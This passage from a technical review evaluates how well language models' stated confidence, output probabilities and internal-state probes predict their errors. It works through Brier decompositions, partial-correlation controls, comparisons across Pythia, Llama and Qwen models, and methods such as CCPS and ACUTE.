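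But larger models can be consistent across formats. Bhattacharyya and colleagues replaced a scale from 1 to 10 with ten phrases and measured absolute agreement between the two, where 1 is perfect. For confidence, agreement was 0.95 for a small version of GPT-5.2, 0.94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.88 for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and 0.78 for Llama 3.3 70B. *I-CALM* (2026) also found consistent results when it changed the confidence scale for GPT-4o mini on PopQA. These tests were easier than Ghosh and colleagues', because ten ordered phrases resemble a ten-point scale much more than a choice between answering and passing does, so model size may explain only part of the difference.

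The question the prompt asks also matters. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had models rate their own effort, ability and confidence, and the effort ratings were most often the best predictor of errors.

In Ghosh and colleagues' data, the pooled rank correlation between raw stated confidence and the probe's score was only 0.09. Zhang and colleagues found a similarly weak link between stated confidence and answer probability across 30 models.

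### The best ECE and the worst Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a confidence score and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Unlike ECE, it doesn't favor constant scores. For the ten invented answers in the first section, the constant score of 0.6 had a perfect ECE, but its Brier score is 0.240, slightly worse than the top probabilities' 0.227.

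The meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts in 1973. With the answers sorted into bins by score, as for ECE, *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) gives the formula, here in slightly different notation:

$$\text{Brier} \approx \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(\bar p_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

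Bin $k$ holds a share $w_k$ of the answers, with an average score of $\bar p_k$ and an accuracy of $\bar y_k$. The overall accuracy is $\bar y$. Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between the bins, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy, so it is the same for every signal tested on the same answers.

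Accuracy was 28.15% on the 842 questions from the first section, for which Ghosh and colleagues had all three signals. Uncertainty is therefore 0.2815 × 0.7185 = 0.2023, which is also the Brier score of a forecast that always gives 28.15%.

| Signal | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Reliability − resolution + uncertainty | Reported Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.0017 | 0.0316 | 0.1724 | 0.1713 |
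| Probe | 0.050 | 0.0022 | 0.0515 | 0.1529 | 0.1524 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.070 | 0.0081 | 0.0637 | 0.1466 | 0.1465 |

The formula reproduces the reported Brier scores to within about 0.001. The match isn't exact because the formula ignores how scores vary inside each bin. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) also describes this gap.

Stated confidence did best on both ECE and reliability, which measure the same kind of error. It beat sampling agreement by 0.006 on reliability but trailed it by 0.032 on resolution, about five times as much. The Brier score was 15% lower with stated confidence than with a constant forecast of 28.15%, 25% lower with the probe and 28% lower with sampling agreement.

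Stated confidence had such good reliability because the team had recalibrated it. Recalibration can replace an overconfident "90" with the actual accuracy of such answers, but it can't separate two answers with the same score, so the recalibrated scores stayed close to the average accuracy.

Even the resolution of 0.032 may overstate how well stated confidence separates right from wrong answers, because the 842 questions come from ten cells of different difficulty. Suppose a model is right on 10% of the questions in one cell and 50% in another of equal size. A forecast that gives every question its cell's accuracy has a resolution of 0.04, although it can't tell right answers from wrong ones within either cell. When Ghosh and colleagues recalibrated the signals within each cell, the pooled correlation between stated confidence and the probe rose from 0.09 to 0.83, mostly because both signals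 now reflected the cell's difficulty.

The probe came second, as expected, because it was trained to predict disagreement and so can at best approximate sampling agreement. However, it needs only one forward pass instead of ten sampled answers. The order differs in other tests. On medical questions, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that a probe that used only the question beat sampling agreement by 0.06 to 0.11 in AUROC. P(True), the output-based score from the previous section, did about as well as the probe in the two largest models.

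### Controls that change the result

A probe can score well for reasons that have nothing to do with confidence, and each of the following controls catches a different one.

The first check is to shuffle the labels. As the section on recording features explained, a probe with few training examples can fit even random labels, and each probe here had at most 300. Ghosh and colleagues retrained each probe on 20 random shufflings and required the probe trained on the real labels to do better. This catches overfitting and some programming errors, but it misses shortcuts in the wording because shuffling also breaks the link between wording and labels. Detecting those shortcuts requires a question-only baseline, which reduced the recall result more than any other check.

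The layer-zero check from the section on recording features excluded one cell here, the 7B base model on hard MATH problems, which scored 0.634. A leak could explain this score, but so could the prompts' final tokens. The base model's prompts had no chat template, so they may have ended in different tokens, such as a question mark or a full stop.

Held-out questions protect against overfitting only if researchers don't also use them to choose the best layer. With 100 questions split evenly between the two labels, a useless probe's AUROC has a standard error of about 0.06, and the best of 21 independent useless probes would score 0.61 on average. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real bias is smaller. But Ghosh and colleagues measured the onsets and the best depths on the calibration questions, so a final check on the test questions matters. For the smallest model on hard MATH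 problems, the probe scored 0.71 at its onset and 0.33 on the test questions. The team advises treating this result as noise, because it comes from only 16 usable calibration questions and 12 test questions.

The grading also needs a separate check for each type of question. The five grading errors described earlier were all in mathematics, so agreement for the mathematics grader was only about 90%. Marking right answers as wrong can make a good confidence signal look worse. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right, the grader marks 10 of those as wrong, and the true AUROC is 0.80. A fifth of the answers marked wrong are actually right. If the grader's errors are unrelated to the confidence score, the measured AUROC falls to 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.74.

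## Do internal features add anything to the output probabilities, and does it hold across models?

Even after controls with shuffled labels, held-out questions and text baselines, a successful probe may still only be detecting the model's output confidence. If a model is wrong more often when its output probabilities are spread out, a probe that detects the spread will predict errors without adding any information to those probabilities.

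In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), linear regressions on hidden states predicted the probability of the text so far moderately well. Adding that probability as an input to a grammar probe hardly improved the probe, presumably because the hidden states already contained it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that in Gemma 3 27B, activations just before the answer predicted correctness slightly less well than calibrated output confidence did (AUROC 0.59 against 0.62).

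### Partial correlation in eight tokens

A partial correlation measures how closely two quantities are related after accounting for a third. In this invented example, two probes predict the loss (the model's prediction error) on eight tokens.

| Token | Top probability | Loss | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
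| 5 | 0.1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.1 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 7 | 7 | 3 |

Probe A looks better, with a correlation of 0.80 with loss against 0.45 for probe B. But among tokens with the same top probability, probe A's scores have no relation to loss, while probe B orders the tokens perfectly. For a probe score $x$, loss $y$ and low confidence $z$, the formula is

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

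Probe A's scores and the loss each have a correlation of 0.894 with low confidence, so the numerator of Probe A's partial correlation with the loss is 0.80 − 0.894², which is zero. Probe B's scores are unrelated to confidence, and its partial correlation is 1. Ranking the probes by raw correlation with the loss would put Probe A first, even though it adds nothing to what confidence already predicts.

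### Removing confidence from a probe

Carmichael applied this kind of control to next-token predictions on Wikipedia text:

1. Record the loss, the top probability and one layer's hidden state at every token.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts loss from the top probability and the length of the hidden state.
3. Label each token by whether its loss is above or below the regression's prediction.
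4. Train a linear probe to predict that label from the hidden state.
5. On held-out text, calculate the partial rank correlation between the probe's score and the actual loss, controlling for top probability and hidden-state length.

The probe therefore has to find tokens on which the model does worse than its confidence suggests. The table shows how much of the correlation remains with each added control.

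| Controls | GPT-2 (124M) | Qwen 2.5 7B | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| Top probability | 0.289 | 0.236 | 0.092 |
| Top probability and length | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
| Top probability, length and entropy | 0.211 | 0.103 | 0.035 |

Controlling for top probability and length removed an average of 60.3% of the raw correlation across 14 models from six families (range 43.8% to 75.8%), so most of what these probes detected was output confidence.

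The last row deserves more weight than it gets in the paper, which compares models using the two-control figures. If a model's probabilities are accurate, its average loss at a position equals the entropy of its output there. Entropy is therefore the natural output-side predictor of loss, and it can differ between two distributions with the same top probability. Carmichael considers a partial correlation of 0.15 or less too weak to be a reliable signal. Qwen 2.5 7B falls below that threshold when entropy is controlled for, although the paper classes it among the models with a healthy signal. The comparison is rough because the threshold comes from the two-control version, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice of output measure.

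Simple statistics of the hidden state did worse than the trained probe. In GPT-2, four hand-made measures had partial correlations between −0.110 and −0.002, compared with 0.282 for the probe at the same layer. Two of them could hardly have done better, because the analysis already controls for the length of the hidden state. One was that length, and the other was the sum of squared entries, which ranks tokens in the same order. The weak results for the share of active entries (−0.057) and the entropy of the activations (−0.110) are more informative. Carmichael didn't test path measures such as curvature.

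As a stricter control, Carmichael trained a small neural network to predict loss from the last hidden state and added its prediction to the controls. Since the last hidden state determines the whole output distribution, a perfect predictor would capture all the information about loss in the output. About half of GPT-2's signal remained after this control was added (0.140 of 0.288 at layer 8), so a middle layer seems to hold some information about errors that is hard to recover from the last hidden state.

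This evidence shows at most that the signal is hard to recover. The network has only 64 hidden units and has to approximate quantities such as entropy, which the softmax gives exactly from more than 50,000 logits. Widening it to 512 units made no difference in Qwen 2.5 7B, which is evidence against a simple lack of capacity. But Carmichael applied the entropy control and the last-layer control separately, so a signal that remains under each control alone might disappear when both are applied together.

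### Pythia models of different shapes

The signal that internal features add to the output probabilities varies a lot between models. The best evidence comes from the Pythia models, which share a tokenizer and type of optimizer. They were also trained on the same text, except for one run that used a version without duplicates.

| Pythia model | Layers | Attention heads per layer | Partial correlation | With last-layer control |
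|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 0.301 | 0.147 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 0.382 | 0.169 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 0.105 | 0.043 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| 1.4B, duplicates removed | 24 | 16 | 0.100 | −0.012 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 0.208 | 0.088 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 0.240 | 0.110 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 0.238 | 0.097 |

The three runs with 24 layers and 16 heads all end up near 0.10, and the others are between 0.21 and 0.38. Size can't explain the gap, because the 1B model keeps its signal even though it falls between the two sizes with weak signals. Depth alone can't explain it either, because deeper models also keep their signal.

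This still doesn't show that having 24 layers and 16 heads is the cause. No other Pythia model has either 24 layers or 16 heads, so their effects can't be separated, and learning rate and batch size also change with model size. Two models picked at random from the eight sizes have a 1 in 28 chance of being the two weakest (p = 0.036), but that figure is only meaningful if Carmichael had singled out this configuration before seeing the results.

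Saved versions from the training run show that the 1.4B model had the signal and lost it. Here it is beside the 1B model, which has hidden states of the same width:

| Training tokens seen | Pythia 1B | Pythia 1.4B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.303 | 0.314 |
| 34 billion | 0.134 | 0.123 |
| 67 billion | 0.252 | 0.113 |
| 134 billion | 0.257 | 0.214 |
| 268 billion | 0.206 | 0.125 |
| 300 billion | 0.246 | 0.106 |

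Both models got better at predicting text over this period, and the 1.4B model was the better of the two by the end. A linear probe can therefore become worse at detecting a model's errors even as the model improves.

Carmichael concludes that training erases the signal in one architecture and preserves it in the other, but the signal also varies widely within a single run. At 134 billion tokens the 1.4B model was in the healthy range, and at 34 billion the 1B model was below the threshold. Attributing the difference to architecture should therefore ideally rest on several runs of each architecture from different random starting points. The results from the 410M model and the second 1.4B run do make chance a less likely explanation.

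### Llama, Qwen and Mistral

The comparison between model families is observational, because the families differ in training data, training methods and much else. At about 3 billion parameters, the partial correlation is 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 and 0.091 for Llama 3.2. It stays between 0.21 and 0.28 for Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The Llama 3B value is much lower than the 1B model's 0.286 and close to the 0.093 of the 8B model (Llama 3.1).

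Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both have 32 layers, 32 heads and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, but Mistral scores 0.313 and Llama scores 0.093. This difference is hard to reconcile with the paper's title, *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*. At most, architecture matters among models trained the same way, and changing the training changes which models lose the signal. Anyone planning to rely on such a probe would have to measure the signal in the particular model.

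### Circular labels, linear probes and token loss

Carmichael removes confidence from the labels and then controls for it again in the evaluation, which may be circular. A straight line can't capture a curved relationship between confidence and loss, so the labels may still depend on confidence, and the partial correlation may not remove all of that remaining dependence.

Several checks make it unlikely that this is the whole explanation, though none of them covers entropy. Replacing the two controls with a neural network that can model nonlinear relationships left GPT-2's signal at 0.319, slightly higher than before. Fitting the regression on separate documents changed the signal in the four models tested by at most 0.017, and a probe trained on shuffled labels scored 0.014.

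Probes trained on Wikipedia kept 45% to 75% of their signal on general web text, but probes trained directly on web text failed in six of seven models. Carmichael reasonably counts these failures as evidence that the procedure doesn't create a false signal, but they also mean that the result depends on having clean training text.

A linear probe could miss a signal that is encoded nonlinearly. Small neural networks recovered slightly more signal, but they didn't bring the weak models up to the others' level. On test text, Pythia 1.4B rose from 0.129 to 0.172 and Llama 3.2 3B from 0.088 to 0.102. The two groups are close at the boundary, though, since Gemma 3 1B, which isn't classed as weak, reached only 0.198 with the same kind of network.

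The most serious limitation is that the probe's target, loss on Wikipedia text, measures how unexpected the actual next word was, so a good prediction can have a high loss because the writer chose a synonym. The GPT-2 probe had a much higher partial correlation on Python code (0.539) than on Wikipedia, perhaps because it detects structural difficulty such as where a bracket closes. People most want an internal signal for confident falsehoods, but probing was close to useless on those that TruthfulQA elicits, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.57 in three instruction-tuned models.

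### One error in eight

To estimate a probe's practical value, Carmichael ran one alongside a confidence monitor on three question sets (SQuAD, MedQA and TruthfulQA). Each flagged the 20% of answers it rated most doubtful. In seven of nine combinations of model and question set, errors that only the probe caught made up 10.9% to 13.4% of all errors. The abstract describes this as catching about one in eight of the confident errors that output confidence misses, but those percentages are shares of all errors, including those the confidence monitor caught.

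Flagging answers at random would also catch some errors that the confidence monitor misses. On Wikipedia text with GPT-2, random flagging would catch 13.0% of errors this way, and the probe caught 14.9%. At a flag rate of 10%, random flagging would catch 8.1%, and the probe caught 10.8%.

Carmichael didn't calculate how many of the confidence monitor's missed errors random flagging would catch on the question sets, but a rough estimate is possible for MedQA, a medical exam. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct got 40% of the MedQA questions wrong. The confidence monitor flagged 20% of questions, so it could have caught at most half of the errors, or a fifth if it was no better than chance. It therefore missed 50% to 80% of the errors. Flagging 20% of questions at random would have caught a fifth of those, or 10% to 16% of all errors. The probe's 13.4% is within that range.

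Two monitors also flag more answers than one, so a fairer comparison would be with a confidence monitor allowed to flag as many answers as both together, especially since Carmichael found confidence more precise than the probe at every flag rate. The "one in eight" figure is a real count of errors caught, but it isn't evidence that the probe is worth adding.

### Testing whether the model used its usual method

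Confidence might be unreliable when inputs change in ways the model rarely saw in training. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested an alternative in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. For tasks where researchers know roughly how the model finds its answer, they checked whether it was still working that way.

To complete "After Lena and Omar arrived, Omar handed the keys to" with "Lena", a model can work out whether the name that isn't repeated came first or second. The team's method, counterfactual simulation, first locates the part of the hidden state that holds this variable. For a new prompt, the team copies that part into the hidden states of other prompts, which have different names and which the model had answered correctly. If the new prompt's variable is "first", the model should now name the first person in each of the other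 prompts. The more often it does, the higher the new prompt's score.

The main tests used Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These are the AUROCs for predicting correctness on three of the five tasks, using the best of four versions of output confidence. The ordinary probe reads the last prompt token.

| Task | Input | Output confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? | original | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
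| | different currency sign | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Who received the object? | original | 0.94 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| | names from another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| MMLU | original | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| | distracting text added | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

The ordinary probes' scores fell the most when the inputs changed, so a probe that beats output confidence on familiar questions can do worse than output confidence on unfamiliar ones. Counterfactual simulation had the highest score on eight of ten changed inputs. On the original MMLU, none of the internal methods beat output confidence. Huang and colleagues point out that MMLU's subjects share little beyond the multiple-choice format, so there is hardly any common method to check for.

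The method needs a lot of prior knowledge. On the currency test, its score of 0.86 relied on a rule for recognising the answer in the model's text, and a version that used only the probabilities of the first tokens scored 0.62. The method also needs extra forward passes for every question. Huang and colleagues compared the scores but didn't combine them, so they didn't measure how much one adds to the other. Still, gaps of 0.2 on changed inputs are too large to dismiss, and they suggest that internal features may help most where output confidence becomes unreliable.

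These results show that a model closely related to Llama 3.1 8B has internal features that predict correct answers well. Carmichael's finding of a weak signal about token loss in Llama 3.1 8B therefore doesn't imply that the model has no usable signal about its answers.

### Disturbing the final hidden state

*Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2025) introduces CCPS, a method that measures how easily a small disturbance would change an answer. For each token of the answer, CCPS pushes the final hidden state in the direction that lowers that token's probability fastest, in five steps of increasing size. A classifier trained on right and wrong answers then receives the original probabilities and entropy, the same quantities after each push, and the size of the push that changes the most likely token.

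The table gives AUROCs on MMLU. The two comparison methods are LitCab, which learns an adjustment to the model's logits, and calibration tuning, which fine-tunes the model to judge its own answers.

| Model | Multiple choice: better rival | Multiple choice: CCPS | Open-ended: better rival | Open-ended: CCPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
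| Mistral Small 24B | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

CCPS was clearly better than the two other methods on multiple choice in three of the four models. Its expected calibration error (ECE) there was about 0.06, compared with 0.08 to 0.43 for the better-calibrated of the other two.

Although CCPS works on a hidden state, it tells us little about whether earlier processing adds to the output. The direction of the push is

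$$\nabla_h(-\ln p_t) = W_U^\top(p-e_t)$$

where $p$ is the output distribution and $e_t$ has a 1 for the chosen token and 0 elsewhere. It depends only on the output probabilities and on the fixed token vectors in the unembedding matrix. If only two tokens matter, the push needed to change the answer is the gap between their logits divided by the distance between their vectors. With a gap of 2 and vectors 0.5 apart, it takes a push of 4. If the two tokens are always the same answer letters, the distance never changes, and the size of the push is just the logit gap in other units.

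CCPS is therefore better evidence that the top probability leaves out useful information contained in the full output distribution. The classifier also receives the original entropy, which Khanmohammadi and colleagues found consistently important, so the comparison with other methods doesn't isolate the contribution of the pushes.

### Adding activations to recalibrated confidence

*The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor to MICE that needs less compute. MICE compared each layer's draft of a tool call with the final one. ACUTE trains a random forest on activations from the answer, with the answer's probability as an extra input. The team tested six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on MMLU, tool calls and one-sentence summaries of scientific papers.

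Their measure, EURO, scores decisions. If $u$ is the confidence required before trusting an answer, then

$$\text{EURO}(u) = \frac{(1-u)\,N_{\text{right and trusted}} + u\,N_{\text{wrong and rejected}}}{(1-u)\,N_{\text{right}} + u\,N_{\text{wrong}}}$$

The table gives the average over all values of $u$. Perfect decisions score 1, but a useless estimator scores well above 0. For example, a constant confidence of 0.5 scores 0.75 for a model that is right half the time.

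| Method | MMLU | Tool calls | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Answer probability, recalibrated | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| ACUTE, best early layer | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| ACUTE, best late layer | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| ACUTE, 20 components from every layer | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Activations helped on MMLU and much more on tool calls, but hardly at all on summaries. The tool-call result depends on a weak baseline, since recalibrated answer probability was practically uninformative there (a constant forecast scored 0.777). This may be partly because answer probability is the product of all the token probabilities, which penalises long calls and can hide a single doubtful argument.

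Better output measures exist for long answers. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) compares its probe with six such measures, including the highest entropy at any token, the lowest top-token probability, and the average gap between the two most probable tokens. A classifier trained on all six would be a stronger baseline for ACUTE.

Subramani and colleagues also found that removing the answer probability from two versions of ACUTE changed the average EURO by at most 0.002. As with the grammar probe, the activations probably already contain most of the information in the output confidence, so this result doesn't mean that output confidence is useless.

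*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) tested this more directly by adding hidden states to a strong output baseline for a Qwen and a Llama model. On multiple-choice questions, this raised AUROC by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a knowledge base, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004, even though hidden states predicted errors better there than on multiple choice, because the baseline was already close to perfect. Liang and colleagues measured similarly small gains on trivia and MMLU, from almost nothing to 0.024. Eusebi and colleagues found larger gains, but over top probability alone, which is an easier baseline.

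The answer also depends on what else is in the baseline. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* started with a baseline of answer length and token confidence. Once question difficulty was added, hidden states from early in the model's reasoning helped little in comparing answers to different questions. But they still helped distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, which neither the question's difficulty nor its wording can do.

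A probe can be useful without being more accurate than output measures, because it can give a warning earlier. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) describes this as the only advantage unique to probes. Its probes give a signal before the first output token, while its two output measures, length-adjusted answer probability and average entropy, require the finished answer. But the entropy of the first token's distribution is available just as early, so a probe on the prompt should have to outperform that measure too.

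## Does the confidence a model states follow its internal state?

Users who see only a model's text have to rely on the confidence it states. Zhang and colleagues measured how closely stated confidence follows output probabilities in 30 open Llama, Mistral and Qwen models.

### Averages and single answers

On eight tasks with fixed answer options, the models gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 10. The team compared this score with the probability of the chosen option, using a softmax over the options alone. They averaged both quantities over all the answers in each "setting", a combination of task, model and prompt. Across settings, the two averages had a correlation of 0.48. Among single answers within a setting, the average correlation was only 0.135, as reported in the first section.

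An invented example with four answers in each of three settings shows how both can be true:

| Setting | Answer probabilities | Stated confidence | Averages | Correlation within the setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 | 5, 7, 5, 7 | 0.5 and 6 | 0 |
| B | 0.6, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8 | 6, 8, 6, 8 | 0.7 and 7 | 0 |
| C | 0.8, 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 | 7, 9, 7, 9 | 0.9 and 8 | 0 |

Across settings, the average stated score and the average probability have a correlation of 1. Within each setting, though, the stated score can't be used to tell which answers have the higher probability. Anyone deciding whether to trust a particular answer needs to know the correlation within a setting.

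Part of the 0.48 correlation also comes from mixing base and instruction-tuned models. The instruction-tuned models had higher answer probabilities and also stated higher confidence, which is enough to make the averages rise together. The correlation between averages was 0.26 among base models alone and −0.005 among instruction-tuned models alone.

### Bunched scores

Zhang and colleagues explain the split by how tightly the scores cluster. Instruction-tuned models often have answer probabilities close to 1 and state confidences near the top of the scale. The team calls stated confidence a "lossy channel" because many internal states produce the same number. In their regressions, a wider spread of stated scores was associated with a higher correlation within settings, but also with a larger gap between the stated score and the answer probability. Spreading the scores out therefore doesn't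 by itself make them accurate.

On single answers, instruction-tuned models had an average correlation of 0.172, against 0.118 for base models, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.054). But their stated confidence was less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.287 against 0.191. By contrast, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) found that instruction tuning consistently improved the calibration of stated confidence on multiple-choice questions in several languages. The effect therefore seems to depend on the models and prompts. The paper also found that token probabilities were the best calibrated measure and stated numbers the worst.

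When Zhang and colleagues put praise, criticism or irrelevant text before the question, the models' stated confidence rose but became less closely linked to answer probability. Asking the models to report their final-layer probabilities made no significant difference. Stated confidence can still be useful. When GPT-4.1 nano answered each question 16 times, weighting the votes by stated confidence raised accuracy from 73% to 78%.

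Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, describes an extreme case of bunching. Qwen2-VL-2B identified the food in 100 photographs under 19 conditions, such as blur and glare. Its average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition, even when severe darkening cut accuracy from 99% to 22%. The average probability of the answer's tokens usually separated right from wrong answers much better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.91 against 0.69 under severe glare. The gap on the clean photographs (0.92 against 0.49) means little because the model made only one error there. On the darkest photographs, where it made 78 errors, token probability did no better than stated confidence (0.62 against 0.68).

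Zhang and colleagues call answer probability "internal confidence", but they measured it at the output. For two tasks with free-form answers, they used semantic entropy, which also comes from the output. A model could base its stated confidence on hidden states that its answer probability doesn't reflect, and the correlations would still be low. Researchers have to look at the hidden states to find out whether models do this.

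### Where Gemma's stated confidence comes from

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, a Google DeepMind study from March 2026, traces how Gemma 3 27B rates its confidence in its answers to TriviaQA questions. The prompt starts with the question, followed by the answer the model gave earlier, a newline and the rating instructions, and ends with "Confidence:". The model then picks one of ten confidence phrases.

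The model could work out its confidence at the final colon, when it has to state it, or work it out earlier and store it. The newline after the answer can distinguish the two. Because attention doesn't use later positions, the hidden state at the newline can't contain anything about the rating instructions. If changing this state changes the rating, the model had already stored something there that the rating depends on. The researchers changed it in four ways:

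- **Steering.** They took 25 answers with very high stated confidence and 25 with very low, all of them correct, and calculated the difference between the average hidden states. Adding this difference at the newline raised the ratings and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly at layers 21 to 25 of 62.
- **Patching.** They replaced the answer's token embeddings with averages, which lowered confident ratings to the bottom of the scale. Restoring the newline's original state at one layer brought back part of the confidence.
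- **Noising.** They replaced the newline's state with an average over 100 other questions, which partly disrupted the ratings.
- **Swapping.** They copied the newline's state from an answer with low stated confidence into the run for one with high stated confidence, and the rating fell. The reverse swap raised it. Swaps between answers with similar ratings had less effect, so the state carries information about confidence and not only about the answer's content.

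These interventions worked at the final colon mainly from about layer 30 onward, and they had almost no effect at the token just after the newline. This order suggests that the model stores an estimate at the newline and retrieves it later.

The researchers then blocked attention between chosen positions, using a shorter prompt in which the model gives its rating as a digit. Blocking the final colon from attending to the question or answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than in a control condition, while blocking it from attending to the newline changed up to 21%. So at the final colon, the model doesn't seem to compute its confidence afresh from the answer. But most ratings stayed the same even when the newline was blocked, so the newline is probably not the only place the confidence is stored.

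The experiments show that the estimate forms before the model is asked for a rating. The study describes it as forming automatically while the model answers, but the experiments don't show this timing, because the model was reading a finished answer that the prompt described as its own.

The average log-probability of the answer's tokens explained only 8.4% of the variation in stated confidence. Some of the remaining variation is noise, since the model's ratings of the same questions in two different prompts had a correlation of only 0.63. Correcting for this would raise the share explained to about 13%. Hidden states at the newline explained considerably more, so stated confidence reflects more than the answer's probability. However, stated confidence predicted correctness less well than the log-probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75.

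The main results also held in Qwen 2.5 7B, although steering had a weaker effect there.

In a follow-up, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma whether its own answers were right. It confirmed 98% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones. A probe of its internal state at the newline predicted these verdicts with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.908 for a combination of stated confidence, log-probability and actual correctness. The team concludes that stated confidence reflects only part of the model's internal evaluation. However, the comparison favours the probe, because the newline state came from the same prompt as the verdict, while the stated confidence came from an earlier one. The probe also predicts Gemma's verdicts, which were often wrong, rather than whether its answers are right.

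### Forecasts before and after reasoning

Reasoning models write a long text before they answer, so their confidence has more time to change. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studies this in Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to predict news events. The prompt contains a question, such as where a court hearing will take place, and usually some news articles. The model reasons, gives an answer and states the probability that the answer is right.

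The team trained probes on hidden states from the prompt and the reasoning to predict whether the answer would be correct. They did the same for two general-purpose GLM models.

| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.758 | 0.756 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

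For the specialised forecaster, the probe had less than half the calibration error of the stated confidence but ranked the answers no better. When the model stated a confidence of about 0.93, it was right 70% of the time. This comparison favours the probe because only the probe was trained on labels. The same was true of Kyriakou and colleagues' multilingual test. In a mathematics test with a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence, Sarfati and colleagues also recalibrated the stated confidence. The recalibrated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), but the probe still ranked the answers better (an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best other measure).

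The GLM probes also had higher AUROCs than stated confidence did. Some of this advantage could come from reasoning text that already contained the answer or a probability. After the team removed such cases, the advantage was clear only for GLM-4.5-Air.

To test how much the reasoning matters, the team forced the larger Eternis-Forecaster 32B to answer immediately by inserting an empty reasoning section after the prompt. They then compared these answers with the model's normal forecasts. Average stated confidence per question was nearly the same with and without reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.90). The immediate answer matched the most common reasoned answer on 67% of questions, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

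A match of 67% is higher than it seems, because reasoned answers also differ from each other. In the 8B model, the most common answer to a question made up at most 66% of the model's answers to that question on average. Still, reasoning changed the answer on a third of the questions while the stated confidence barely changed, so that confidence may reflect the question more than the particular answer.

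A model's stated forecast can track changes in its internal state even when the stated level is wrong. In 1,792 cases where one news article was removed or a misleading one was added, the 8B model's stated forecast and the probe's estimate from its hidden states moved in the same direction 84% of the time. The written reasoning was a less reliable guide to these changes. In 23% of the cases where removing an article clearly moved the forecast, the reasoning changed no more than it would between repeated runs.

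### Teaching a model to state the probe's estimate

A probe can't help users who see only text. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, from September 2026, describes a way to train a model to state the probe's estimate itself:

1. A reasoning model answers each TriviaQA training question 20 times, stating its confidence.
2. A linear probe, trained on correctness, scores each response from the hidden state between the reasoning and the answer.
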